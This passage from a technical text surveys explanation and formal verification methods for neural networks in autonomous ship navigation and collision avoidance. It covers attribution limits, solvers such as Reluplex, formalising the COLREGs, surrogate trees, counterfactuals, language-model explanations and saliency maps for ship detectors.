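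The theorem compares two candidate behaviours, say "the turn grows" and "the turn shrinks". Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models whose turn grows, that the user answers "grows". Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models whose turn shrinks, that the user answers "shrinks". For any way of deriving the answer from the shares alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "grows" scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. No way of using the shares can guarantee a better combination of scores than these.

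An attribution can be faithful and still mislead an officer who wants to know what happens next. For example, two networks might take the range to another ship as their only input and both recommend no turn at the baseline range of 10 miles. Network A recommends a turn of 40° at 3 miles, 30° at 4 and 20° at 5, while Network B recommends 20°, 30° and 40° at the same distances. When the other ship is 4 miles away, completeness requires the share of range to be 30° − 0° = 30° for both networks. That share is accurate as a comparison with the baseline, but it doesn't show that the networks respond to an approaching ship in opposite ways.

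A share of zero for AIS data therefore does not show that a network ignores AIS, and a positive share for the other ship's speed does not show that the network would turn further for a faster ship.

The theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so trained networks might behave better than the worst cases in that class. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets of tables and images, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying inputs to which the output was sensitive. Three methods that examine only the network's behaviour near the present input did better on simple tables, but were also comparable to guessing on images. None of these datasets came from ships, so the results don't give an error rate for a planner, but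 they are evidence that the problem is not limited to contrived examples.

Most attribution methods are still correct for linear models, and the gradient, the network's rate of change at the present input, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains another impossibility result, in which standard attributions fail even on very simple functions when one group of inputs is correlated, as range, CPA and TCPA surely are. But it also has a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs. In the example above, a group made up of range and bearing drift could receive the 16° jointly.

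For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the much simpler method of changing the input and running the network again, many times if necessary. The officer in the example would need only one extra run to see that the turn drops to 10°. An accident investigator would likewise learn more from reruns than from a chart of shares.

### Proving a property for every input

Rerunning a network checks one input at a time, and even a small region contains more inputs than anyone could try. Formal verification covers every input in the region at once. An engineer states a property, such as "for every ship within 4 miles and between 30° and 150° to starboard, this output is positive", and a program called a solver searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. If the solver can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

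For example, in the region just described, the invented neuron from earlier has a distance input of at most 0.4, and the sine of the bearing is at least 0.5. Its weights are −1.5 and 2 and its constant is 0.1, so the sum is at least −0.6 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.5. This proves, without running the neuron, that its output is positive throughout the region. If the region also included ships to port, the sum could be positive or negative, and the solver would have to treat these as separate cases. Within each case the neuron follows a linear formula, for which efficient methods exist. The difficulty is the number of cases, which can reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, in a network with 300 such neurons.

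*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that can skip most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities, by letting a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input. The solver repairs these inconsistencies one by one, and splits a neuron into two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. It also keeps tightening the limits on each neuron's value, much as in the calculation above. Often, once the solver had split about a tenth of the neurons, these limits settled the rest.

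Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that resembles a ship's planner but is made for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes and were exploring whether 45 small networks, together under 3 megabytes, could replace it. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If these were a fair sample and produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 500,000. Katz and colleagues still considered such testing insufficient, because it cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points.

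They checked ten properties. Reluplex proved, for 42 networks, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. For another property, it took about 11 hours to find an input on which a network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and retraining was to address it. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, failed on 35 networks. The researchers decided that these networks were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice and the property did not account for this. A counterexample can therefore reveal a mistake in the property rather than in the network.

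Solvers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same ten properties, which make 186 questions across the 45 networks. Three tools answered every question within the limit of 116 seconds each, giving 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove a single property for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four.

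No known method is fast for every network, though. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose answers are quick to check. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives. A single neuron can represent a condition. If a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

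y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

is 1 when at least one alternative is true, and 0 otherwise. A fast method for all networks would thus also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in the class. NP-completeness does not prove that the cost must grow exponentially, nor does it make any particular network hard, as the ACAS Xu results show.

Solvers can also be wrong. The competition includes 100 encoded 3-SAT problems with known answers, and three of the thirteen tools lost points there for incorrect results. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result and 3,164 correct ones in the main part of the competition. Counterexamples are easy to check, but a wrong claim of proof can go unnoticed. On a benchmark of small transformer networks, the type of network behind DETR detectors, one tool reported proofs in all 200 cases and α,β-CROWN in only 123. The benchmark's designers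 had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the first tool was better or mistaken. Ladner and colleagues list having solvers supply proofs as a long-term goal. An authority could then check the proof without trusting the solver. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, but a ship's computer rounds its numbers, so borderline cases may come out differently on board.

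Image recognition is harder to verify than ACAS Xu. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a framework for verifying convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. One competition benchmark uses a simplified YOLO detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a high-definition video frame has about 770 times as many pixels. The best tool proved 66 of 72 properties, each requiring that at least one box still identify the same object when the pixel values change within set limits. Stating what the detector should do is a greater obstacle than the number of weights, as the same tool settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. An engineer can express "this picture, give or take slight noise" as inequalities, but nobody knows how to do so for "every picture that contains a fishing boat". A solver can therefore prove that a detector's output is stable under small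 changes to existing pictures, but not that the detector will find a boat in a new one.

A planner's inputs are distances, bearings and speeds, which are much easier to describe with inequalities. But a proof about single outputs does not show how an encounter will end. In the earlier crossing, a planner that chooses a heading every second would make about 850 choices before the closest point of approach. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

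### Why "obeys the COLREGs" is hard to write as a property

An authority would probably most like a proof that the planner obeys the collision regulations (COLREGs). Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of these rules were the largest contributing factor. Such a proof requires first expressing the rules mathematically. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), a paper on road traffic, distinguishes codification, which puts a rule into logical form, from concretisation, which gives its terms a definite meaning.

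For two ships, codification works fairly well. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, use temporal logic, which adds operators such as G, "at all future times", and F, "at some future time". *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) follows their formalisation, under which an encounter must persist for a set time before the duty to give way begins. In simplified form, the duty in a crossing is

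G( a crossing persists for t₁ → F within t₂: course change ≥ θ ).

Concretisation is harder because someone has to choose t₁, t₂ and θ, and the COLREGs give no values for them. They call for "early" and "substantial" action, and Zhang and colleagues note that terms such as "safe distance" have no standard quantitative definition. If θ is 30°, a turn of 29° violates the formula, though hardly any mariner would object to it. The chosen times also affect whether a ship complies. In simulations for *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), a tanker needed longer to manoeuvre than the formalised rules allowed. Allowing 15 more seconds raised its compliance with one rule to 98% and with all the rules together to 92%.

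The angle chosen to separate head-on from crossing encounters can change a ship's duty. *Staying on Spec* (2026) classifies an encounter as head-on or crossing by the sector from which the other vessel approaches. Suppose a ship on a nearly opposite course lies 7° off own ship's port bow and there is risk of collision. If the head-on sector extends 10° to each side, both ships must turn to starboard. If it extends only 5°, this is a crossing with the other ship to port, and own ship must at first keep her course and speed. Under Rule 14, an officer in doubt should assume that the ships are meeting head-on, but a programmer would have to define doubt to implement this rule.

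When a third ship is present, the rules can conflict and become impossible to satisfy. If another vessel approached from port during the earlier crossing, own ship would have to turn for one vessel and keep her course and speed for the other. Krasowski and Althoff point out that the COLREGs do not specify how to resolve such conflicts, and they restrict their work to two vessels. Every possible planner would fail a solver's check of the pairwise rules in this situation. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) attempts to extend the pairwise rules to larger groups of vessels. Any such extension must also deal with Rule 2, which Yachting Monthly calls the key to applying the rules pragmatically. It holds ships to "the ordinary practice of seamen" and to whatever precautions the "special circumstances of the case" require, and nobody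 can list those circumstances in advance.

Krasowski and Althoff obtain a limited guarantee by restricting the network's choices rather than by verifying the network. A separate program works out which manoeuvres comply with the formalised rules, and the network may choose only among those. If a collision becomes likely, an emergency controller takes over. In their simulations, this planner always complied with the rules and never collided, whereas networks trained without this restriction often broke the rules and collided. The network remains opaque, but how it chooses matters less when every available choice is acceptable. However, the guarantee assumes that the sea is open, with no fixed obstacles, and that the other vessel's position, course and speed are known exactly. It therefore does not cover a boat that the detector misses.

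People disagree about whether the COLREGs should contain numbers. Porathe (2019), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, asks whether autonomous ships require quantified versions of words such as "early" and "substantial". Movaghar (2023), in a legal thesis, argues for keeping the rules qualitative. An Administration could keep them qualitative and still approve numbers for one system in one operational design domain, such as a turn of at least 30° within two minutes on the open sea. Krasowski and Althoff observe that planners often implement the rules indirectly, through cost functions or geometric thresholds, so outsiders cannot easily see how the developers interpreted them. If the interpretation were written as a formula, an inspector who thought 30° too little could object before the ship sailed.

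## Explanation methods tried on networks that steer ships

Most learned planners have no formula that an inspector could object to, so researchers have looked for other ways to find out why these networks steer as they do. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) describes three common types of method: simple decision trees that imitate the network, maps of the image regions that influence it, and scores for the importance of each input. Researchers working on ships have tried trees and importance scores, as well as networks with separately readable parts and language models that write out their reasons. Almost all of this work has been done in simulation. Few of the researchers have tested their explanations on people, a weakness that an earlier review, summarised by Hickling and colleagues, found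 across the wider field.

### A tree that imitates the network

In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) studied a network that docks a vessel in a simulated Trondheim harbour. Its nine inputs include the vessel's position and heading relative to the berth, its speeds and the nearest obstacle. Its five outputs set the force and angle of two stern thrusters and the force of a bow thruster. The network has two hidden layers of 400 neurons each and about 166,000 weights and constants. It learned from about six million simulated steps, using a reward that did not account for the COLREGs.

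To explain a network that steers a ship, researchers fitted a linear model tree as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. Like other decision trees, it puts each situation through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the berth is more than 20 metres away, until the situation reaches an end point called a leaf. Each leaf contains a linear equation for every output.

Suppose the thrust a network commands rises steadily from zero at the berth to 40 kilonewtons (kN) 20 metres away, and stays at 40 kN beyond that. No single straight line fits this well. The program that grows the tree tries many thresholds, fits the best line on each side of each one, and keeps the threshold with the smallest total error. Here it would split at 20 metres, with thrust = 2d below the threshold (d is the distance in metres) and thrust = 40 above it. If there are more inputs, it tries thresholds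 on each of them. It then repeats the search on the leaf with the largest remaining error, and stops at a set number of leaves or when no split reduces the error enough. It never revises an earlier split, so it can miss a good tree whose first split looks unpromising.

Gjærum and colleagues built their trees from 800 of the network's docking runs. They got much better results by fixing the order of the tests, with position and heading first, then obstacles, then speeds.

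| Order of tests | Leaves | Mean error in force of one stern thruster | Mean error in its angle | Mean error in force of bow thruster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 467 | 11.9 kN | 7.9° | 3.8 kN |
| Fixed | 100 | 4.6 kN | 3.4° | 1.8 kN |
| Fixed | 312 | 3.6 kN | 2.5° | 1.3 kN |

The 312-leaf tree is off by an average of about 2% of the stern thruster's 170 kN range. But the standard deviation of that error is 7.8 kN, more than twice the mean. If the errors followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be only about a quarter larger than the mean. The tree must therefore be nearly right most of the time and occasionally badly wrong.

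The explanation comes from the equation in the leaf. If wⱼ is the coefficient of input j and xⱼ its present value, then

share of input j = wⱼxⱼ / Σₖ |wₖxₖ|.

For example, a leaf might compute the bow thruster's force in kN as 4 + 1.5a − 0.5d, where a is the heading error in degrees and d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. With a = 10 and d = 10, the two terms are 15 and −5, so the heading error's share is 75% and the obstacle distance's is −25%. If the heading error fell to zero, its share would also be zero, although each further degree would still change the force by 1.5 kN. This matters in docking because the position and heading errors approach zero at the berth, where the vessel has least room, so an operator would learn more from the coefficient than from the share.

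The shares also leave out the tests that led to the leaf. In the thrust example, a vessel 60 metres from the berth falls in the leaf where thrust is always 40 kN. That leaf's equation has no inputs, so the method gives no explanation, even though the thrust is 40 kN because the vessel is more than 20 metres away.

The network steers the vessel while the tree runs in parallel, so when the two disagree, the shares explain a command the vessel is not following. Gjærum and colleagues shade this gap in their plots for developers. They also propose a simpler display for seafarers, with the inputs merged into distance, speed, obstacle and heading. This display adds up the sizes of the shares across all five outputs, ignoring their signs, so a long bar for "obstacle" does not show whether the obstacle is making the vessel push harder or ease off. A warning when the tree and the network diverge would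 be easy to add and more useful to an operator than another bar. Neither display has been tested with its intended users.

Gjærum and colleagues also used the trees to steer the vessel. From some starting points, the 312-leaf tree docked along almost the same path as the network. On a difficult approach that required a turn, the 467-leaf tree hit the harbour boundary. The other two trees completed that run according to the article's text, but failed according to the caption. On a route close to the harbour's edge, the network docked safely, while all three trees failed according to the caption. A tree with a small average error can therefore still produce a different outcome, because each wrong command slightly changes the vessel's position, and the next command depends on that position.

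### The smallest change that alters the action

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different action. In the earlier crossing, one might be "if the other ship had been a mile further away, the planned course would have been 030° instead of 060°". Such an explanation could also expose a false claim that the ship "gave way under Rule 15". If the turn disappears when the destination moves to port and the other ship stays where it is, the rule was not the reason for the turn. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* applies a related idea to ships under human supervision, contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative.

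Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, used the 312-leaf tree to find counterfactuals for the docking network. Their program starts from the leaf that contains the present situation and works outwards through the tree. In each leaf, it looks for a situation x′ with output y′ that, compared with the present x and y, gives a low value of

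distance between x and x′ − (y − y′)² + a penalty for each input changed.

The program looks for a small change to a few inputs that causes a large change in the output. It then feeds the changed inputs, x′, to the network itself and reports the network's output. This last step makes the method more trustworthy than the shares, because the tree only guides the search. If the tree is wrong, the program may report an uninteresting counterfactual but not a false one. The calculation took 0.036 seconds on average over 250 situations, fast enough for use on board.

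However, a true counterfactual may not be the smallest one. The program measures closeness by the number of branches between two leaves, but two vessels a metre apart can fall on opposite sides of the tree's first test, and the search would then reach the nearer alternative last. The result also depends on how the developer weights the three terms, and Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that another choice might produce better explanations.

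Some counterfactuals are physically impossible. The researchers show this with a pendulum described by the two coordinates of its free end. If only one coordinate changes, the end almost always leaves its circular path. Describing the pendulum by its angle solved the problem, but they expect a similar fix to be much harder for a vessel in a harbour. Ship planners have many linked inputs. If a planner receives positions, velocities and the CPA, then "if the CPA had been half a mile greater, with everything else the same" describes an impossible encounter. A network will still return an answer, but it will probably be unreliable because the network's training included no such inputs.

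People may not welcome counterfactuals either. El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues, in *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, showed several kinds of explanation to seventeen university students who were new to navigation tools. Most kinds raised the students' reported trust or left it unchanged, but counterfactuals lowered it in some cases, perhaps because a different recommendation for a similar situation looked inconsistent. Lower trust may be the right response if a small difference in the situation does change a planner's advice.

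### Networks built in readable parts

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, designed a planner so that people could read parts of it separately. Their method trains two networks together. The actor sets the rudder every five seconds, by up to 5 degrees either way. The critic estimates the total reward that will follow from a rudder angle a, and training pushes the actor towards angles with high estimates. A normal critic produces one number. Theirs consists of sub-task critics, one for reaching the next waypoint and one applied to each other ship in turn, and it adds up their estimates:

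Q(a) = Q_waypoint(a) + Q_ship 1(a) + Q_ship 2(a) + …

The display colours each ship according to the estimate for that ship. To interpret the colours, an officer needs to know what the reward was. During training, the program imposed a penalty whenever another ship entered a zone around own ship, and a larger one if that ship was getting deeper into it. For the 340-metre ship, the zone reaches about 2.2 km ahead, 1.1 km to starboard and 540 metres to port and astern. Each estimate is therefore a forecast of penalties, and a lower value means more danger. It is neither a probability of collision nor a distance, and the reward does not refer to the COLREGs.

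The forecast multiplies the weight of a penalty by 0.98 for each five-second step into the future, so a penalty three minutes away counts about half as much as an immediate one. In the earlier crossing, the closest point of approach was 14 minutes away, or about 170 steps, so a penalty there would have a weight of about 0.03 (0.98¹⁷⁰). The display might therefore hardly colour the other ship when Rule 16 requires early action.

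The estimate also assumes that the actor will keep steering as it has learned to. A ship that the actor can easily avoid should therefore look harmless, even if own ship would hit it by holding its course. Officers who are used to CPA, which assumes that both ships hold course and speed, could misread such an estimate. Also, when separate estimates are added up, no term covers a danger that arises from two ships together, such as one ahead and another that blocks the turn to starboard.

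Yoshioka and Hashimoto trained the planner in simulated encounters with up to six other ships, most of them placed to come close to own ship within 10 to 30 minutes. In the runs they present, own ship kept every other ship out of its zone. They do not report a failure rate over a large sample.

They then tried two ways to show what they call the AI's intention. One compares each estimate for the chosen rudder angle with the estimate for going straight ahead. In one run, own ship turned to starboard after 600 seconds and the collision-avoidance part of the estimate rose, so the turn served to avoid a ship. After 750 seconds, it turned to port. The waypoint part rose and the collision-avoidance part fell, so own ship was returning to its route with slightly more danger.

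The other way uses attention, a mechanism that gives each ship a weight and feeds the weighted average of the ships' data to the rest of the actor. The weights always add up to 1, so at least one ship receives attention even when none matters. In one run, a ship in an overtaking encounter received nearly all the attention after every danger had passed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiply each ship's attention by its danger estimate.

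Even then, the product may not identify the ship that caused the turn. Suppose the actor converts the data on ship A to 0.1 and on ship B to 3, and their attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Ship A then contributes 0.08 to the average and ship B contributes 0.6, so ship B has more than seven times the effect of ship A with a quarter of its attention weight. Multiplying by danger does not correct this, because the danger estimate comes from the critic, which does not steer. The two measures of intention also followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds in the same run, so at least one of them must have been a poor guide to the cause.

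Yoshioka and Hashimoto's actor accepts any number of ships, so an engineer can directly test whether one of them affects the rudder command by deleting it from the input and running the actor again. The researchers do not report doing this.

Press coverage claimed more than the research showed. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025) cites no measurement of trust or error. Its quote from Hashimoto, that explanations can earn the trust of maritime workers, expresses a hope. The 2024 preprint contains no evaluation by mariners and leaves work with experts for future research.

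### Language models that state their reasons

A language model can explain its output in ordinary sentences rather than in colours and percentages that need interpreting. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes a model further trained to recommend manoeuvres under the COLREGs. *WaterVideoQA* (2026) presents NaviMind, a system that answers questions about video from a vessel and looks up the relevant rules. In a head-on example, NaviMind cites Rule 14, under which both vessels turn to starboard, while a general-purpose model advises slowing down and waiting for the other boat to pass.

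An answer like NaviMind's comes closer than any heat map to what a strict reader of the MASS Code would want, but it is also the kind of explanation most likely to be plausible without being faithful. A language model learns from text to produce likely words, and "Rule 14" is likely to appear in any account of a head-on meeting, whatever led to the recommended turn.

A well-worded plan can also be a bad one. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (2026), a language model plans a route that drifts into a turbine tower. The vessel reaches its goal once a separate model of its physics corrects the duration of each step. The paper attributes the failure to language models having learned how people write about drag rather than how drag affects a vessel's path.

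*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, only had to choose a cautious manoeuvre for the vessel to follow after an alarm until a human operator takes over. Ordinary software first finds the water in the camera image and draws up to fifteen numbered paths that stay on it. The model then describes the scene, its implications and the action to take, in at most fifteen words each, and gives the number of a path, or zero to hold position. If the answer is late or malformed, the vessel holds position. The operator can override the system with a joystick at any time.

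The test set had 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The best models scored 0.87 out of 1 for their descriptions. Choosing a path was harder. At least eleven people judged the paths in each scene. The best model picked a path they found acceptable in 68% of scenes and one they rated among the best in 48%. Always holding position would have scored 45% and 38%. With only 40 scenes, the 95% interval for the 68% is 52% to 80%, so the model's advantage over holding position is uncertain. The models were from 2025, and current ones would probably do better on both tasks.

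Higher scores would still not show that the model chose a path for the reasons it stated. Another language model graded the descriptions against notes written by people, without seeing the picture or the chosen path, and the paths were graded in a separate comparison. None of the four main experiments tested whether the stated reasons led to the choices. There is reason to doubt that they did, because some of the worst descriptions missed the hazard entirely but still came with a sensible recommendation, such as slowing down.

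Christensen and colleagues already had most of what they needed to test whether the hazard in a model's explanation affected its choice of path. They had made the fire and sign scenes by editing a hazard into ordinary pictures taken from the vessel. If a model chooses the same path for the original and edited pictures, the fire in its explanation did not affect its choice. This is the same check as deleting a ship from the actor's inputs, and it works on any model without access to its weights.

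They also ran the system five times on a small research vessel, raising the alarm by hand each time. In one run, the model reported a diver's flag on a buoy to starboard, inferred that divers might be in the water and chose a path up the middle of the channel. This explanation fit the path, but a model that had not detected the flag might also have kept to the middle of an open channel. The model took about 30 seconds to answer, and until then the operator had neither a manoeuvre nor an explanation from it.

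### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects this approach for high-stakes decisions. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would itself be a complete model, so people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that matches only in most cases is wrong in the others, and users cannot tell which those are. The docking tree closely fits this second description, since its error is small on average but occasionally large. Gjærum and colleagues accept Rudin's first point, noting that a sufficiently accurate tree could replace the network and that its attributions would then be certain to be correct.

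Rudin also argues that simple, readable models are often as accurate as complex ones when each input has a clear meaning. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age and past offences that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts. A ship planner's inputs, such as distance, bearing and speed, also have clear meanings, so her argument, if correct, should apply to planners too.

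The docking trees did not steer as well as the network, but this is weaker evidence against simple models than it looks. Gjærum and colleagues built their trees to copy a network, using a method that cannot undo a bad split, and did not search for the best readable way to dock a vessel. Their results show that copying a network is hard, which supports Rudin's objection to surrogates as much as it counts against her confidence in simple models.

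Size is a more serious problem. Each leaf has eight coefficients and a constant for each of five outputs, so a 312-leaf tree contains about 14,000 numbers. Gjærum and colleagues concede that nobody could understand any of their trees as a whole. An investigator could still trace a single command through at most a dozen tests to one equation, which is impossible with the network. But an inspector who wanted to know the tree's general behavior would still have to run tests on it or use a solver.

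Rudin's dilemma also does not cover explanations that are incomplete but true. A counterfactual checked on the network describes only two situations, but it is correct about both. It cannot replace the network, but it can show that the destination affected the network's decision and the other ship did not. Her criticism applies best to explanations presented as descriptions of the model's reasoning, such as surrogate trees, attention weights and sentences written by a language model.

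Readable systems can also be wrong. El-Mihoub and colleagues built theirs from explicit rules in the programming language Prolog. It correctly classified all 101 pairs of ships in a standard set of encounters, although the researchers had used the same encounters to choose the angles that separate encounter types. Their printed code for explaining a crossing mistakenly produces a sentence saying that the vessel approaching from starboard must give way. Rule 15 gives that duty to the other vessel, which their sample outputs correctly name. Anybody who knows the rule can find this error by reading a few lines of the code, which is Rudin's point. But the error is in the explanation, not the classification, so even a readable system can give false explanations if somebody writes them separately from its logic.

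*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* weakens what has been the best argument for learned planners, that explicit rules break down when several ships meet. Its planner ranks avoiding collisions above all other duties, but leaves the duties to give way and to keep course and speed unranked because the COLREGs do not rank them. It looks for a set of paths that no ship could improve on by its own ranking. For every broken rule, an auditor can check whether the ship could have kept the rule without doing worse on an equal or more important duty. In one simulated encounter, a ship had to keep its course for a faster ship overtaking it and also turn for one crossing from starboard. It turned, and the audit confirmed that every path that met the first duty would have done worse on avoiding collisions or giving way. The researchers audited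 seven encounters with up to four ships and could justify every violation in this way.

That is a better reason than any method in this section has extracted from a network, but the planner is not ready for use on a ship's bridge. The ships have to exchange their proposed paths, which a fishing boat without the software will not do. Each ship commits to a complete path before the encounter begins. The largest example had about 165,000 combinations of paths to check, and that number grows exponentially with the number of ships. The audit considers only the listed paths, so a violation that appears unavoidable might be avoidable by a path that is not listed.

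These limits concern speed and communication, and engineers could accept a simpler, readable planner in the meantime. The obvious design keeps the planner readable and uses neural networks only for recognition. Rudin's second argument is weaker for recognition, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and no short list of rules can find a ship in a picture. Confining the network to this task also makes its outputs easier to check, since engineers can verify whether a ship was at a given spot, while experienced officers may disagree about the best turn.

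Under this design, a missed ship would leave a clear but misleading record. If the detector overlooked the other vessel in the earlier crossing, and radar and AIS did not show it either, the planner would hold course at 000° and correctly log its reason as "no vessel within 4 miles". An investigator could trace every step of the planner's decision but would still not know why the camera system had missed the ship. The planner also could not take account of anything for which the detector has no label. If nobody had trained the detector on divers' flags, the ship could pass over divers, and the planner's log would still explain the course completely and accurately.

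## Explanation methods for networks that recognise objects at sea

False detections, like missed ships, can mislead even a planner whose reasoning is readable. If a detector mistakes a patch of wake for a vessel on bearing 045°, the planner may turn to starboard and log that it gave way to a crossing vessel. The log would correctly give the planner's reason for turning but would not reveal the detector's mistake. *Explainable AI for Safe Navigation*, an exhibit from the German artificial intelligence research centre DFKI, gives crews reasons for recommended manoeuvres, but it starts from a situation map that already combines the sensor data. Its description mentions no explanation of how a network recognised the vessels on that map.

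Recognition also needs different explanation methods, because nobody could make sense of a separate share for each of the about two million pixels in a high-definition video frame. Methods for images therefore usually produce a heat map, also called a saliency map, laid over the picture.

### How Grad-CAM draws a map

Several recent papers on ship detection use Grad-CAM, a method introduced by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016). It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer, the patterns can be as complex as parts of objects, and the feature maps still show roughly where those parts are.

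To explain the score y for "vessel", a program works out how much y would change if each cell of each feature map rose slightly. It averages these changes over the Z cells of feature map k to get that map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

saliency(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

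Finally, it stretches the grid to the size of the picture and colours it.

Suppose a network has two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to upright structures and the other to broken water, and their weights for the class "vessel" are 0.5 and −0.2.

| Part of the picture | Upright structures | Broken water | Weighted sum | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Superstructure | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
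| Wake | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Hull | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The overlay would be bright on the ship's superstructure and almost blank elsewhere, as most people would hope. If the weight for broken water were 0.6 instead, the wake would score 1.8 and be nearly as bright as the superstructure. A developer should then test the detector on stopped boats, which leave no wake. In the original example, the wake counts against "vessel" but appears blank because the last step discards negative totals. A blank area may therefore be one that the network ignored or one that lowered the score.

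The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells. If that grid were stretched over a frame 1,920 pixels wide, each cell would be about 137 pixels across, far wider than a distant fishing boat.

Grad-CAM was made for networks that give a whole picture one label, but a detector may draw a dozen boxes in one picture. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* that on YOLOv3, an older YOLO detector, Grad-CAM's map highlighted every object of a similar kind instead of only the one in the chosen box. If two ferries were in view, an officer could not tell which detection the map explained.

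Their alternative, D-RISE, needs no access to the network's weights. It hides random parts of the picture 5,000 times, runs the detector on each version and records how closely any resulting box matches the original in position and label. On the resulting map, areas that tend to be visible when the match is good appear bright. The brightest point fell inside the object's box for 97% of detections, compared with 52% for Grad-CAM. However, each picture took about 70 seconds on a data-centre processor, in which time the ships in the earlier crossing would come a third of a mile closer together. That delay may be acceptable in an investigation but not on watch. Zhou, Johnston and Bent's *Det-LIME* (2026) also computes a separate map for each box. They tested it on drone pictures of harbour seals.

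### What the maps reveal about ship recognition

Most recent explanation maps for maritime detectors come from papers that introduce a new detector and compare it with a simpler baseline. *MarShip-DET* shows Grad-CAM maps for eight overhead scenes from the public ship dataset HRSC2016, including crowded harbours and small distant ships. The baseline's maps spread into the background in several scenes, while the full detector's are concentrated on the ships. *SPFDet* reports the same pattern. *ACmixSAR-YOLO11*, which uses satellite radar images, goes further and treats such maps as verification that its new component suppresses clutter.

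*MarShip-DET* is more cautious, noting that the maps alone do not establish accuracy or robustness across all scenes. The caution is justified because a few pictures cannot represent a dataset, and a detector can respond to the right part of a picture and still mislabel it. The pictures are also taken from above, whereas a camera on a ship's bridge films vessels from the side, against waves, glare and other ships.

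Saliency maps are more useful for finding cues that a network should not rely on. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), maps showed that an older image classifier almost always recognised boats by the water around them. It recognised at least one horse only by a copyright mark on the photograph. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that such a classifier would fail on a sailing boat on a trailer. At sea, a detector that relied on open water around a hull could miss a boat lying against a breakwater.

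Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether their method could find a cue they had planted. They put a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box in the training pictures, then varied the dot's position in new ones. The detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only a dot, and the method's map correctly marked the dot as the cause.

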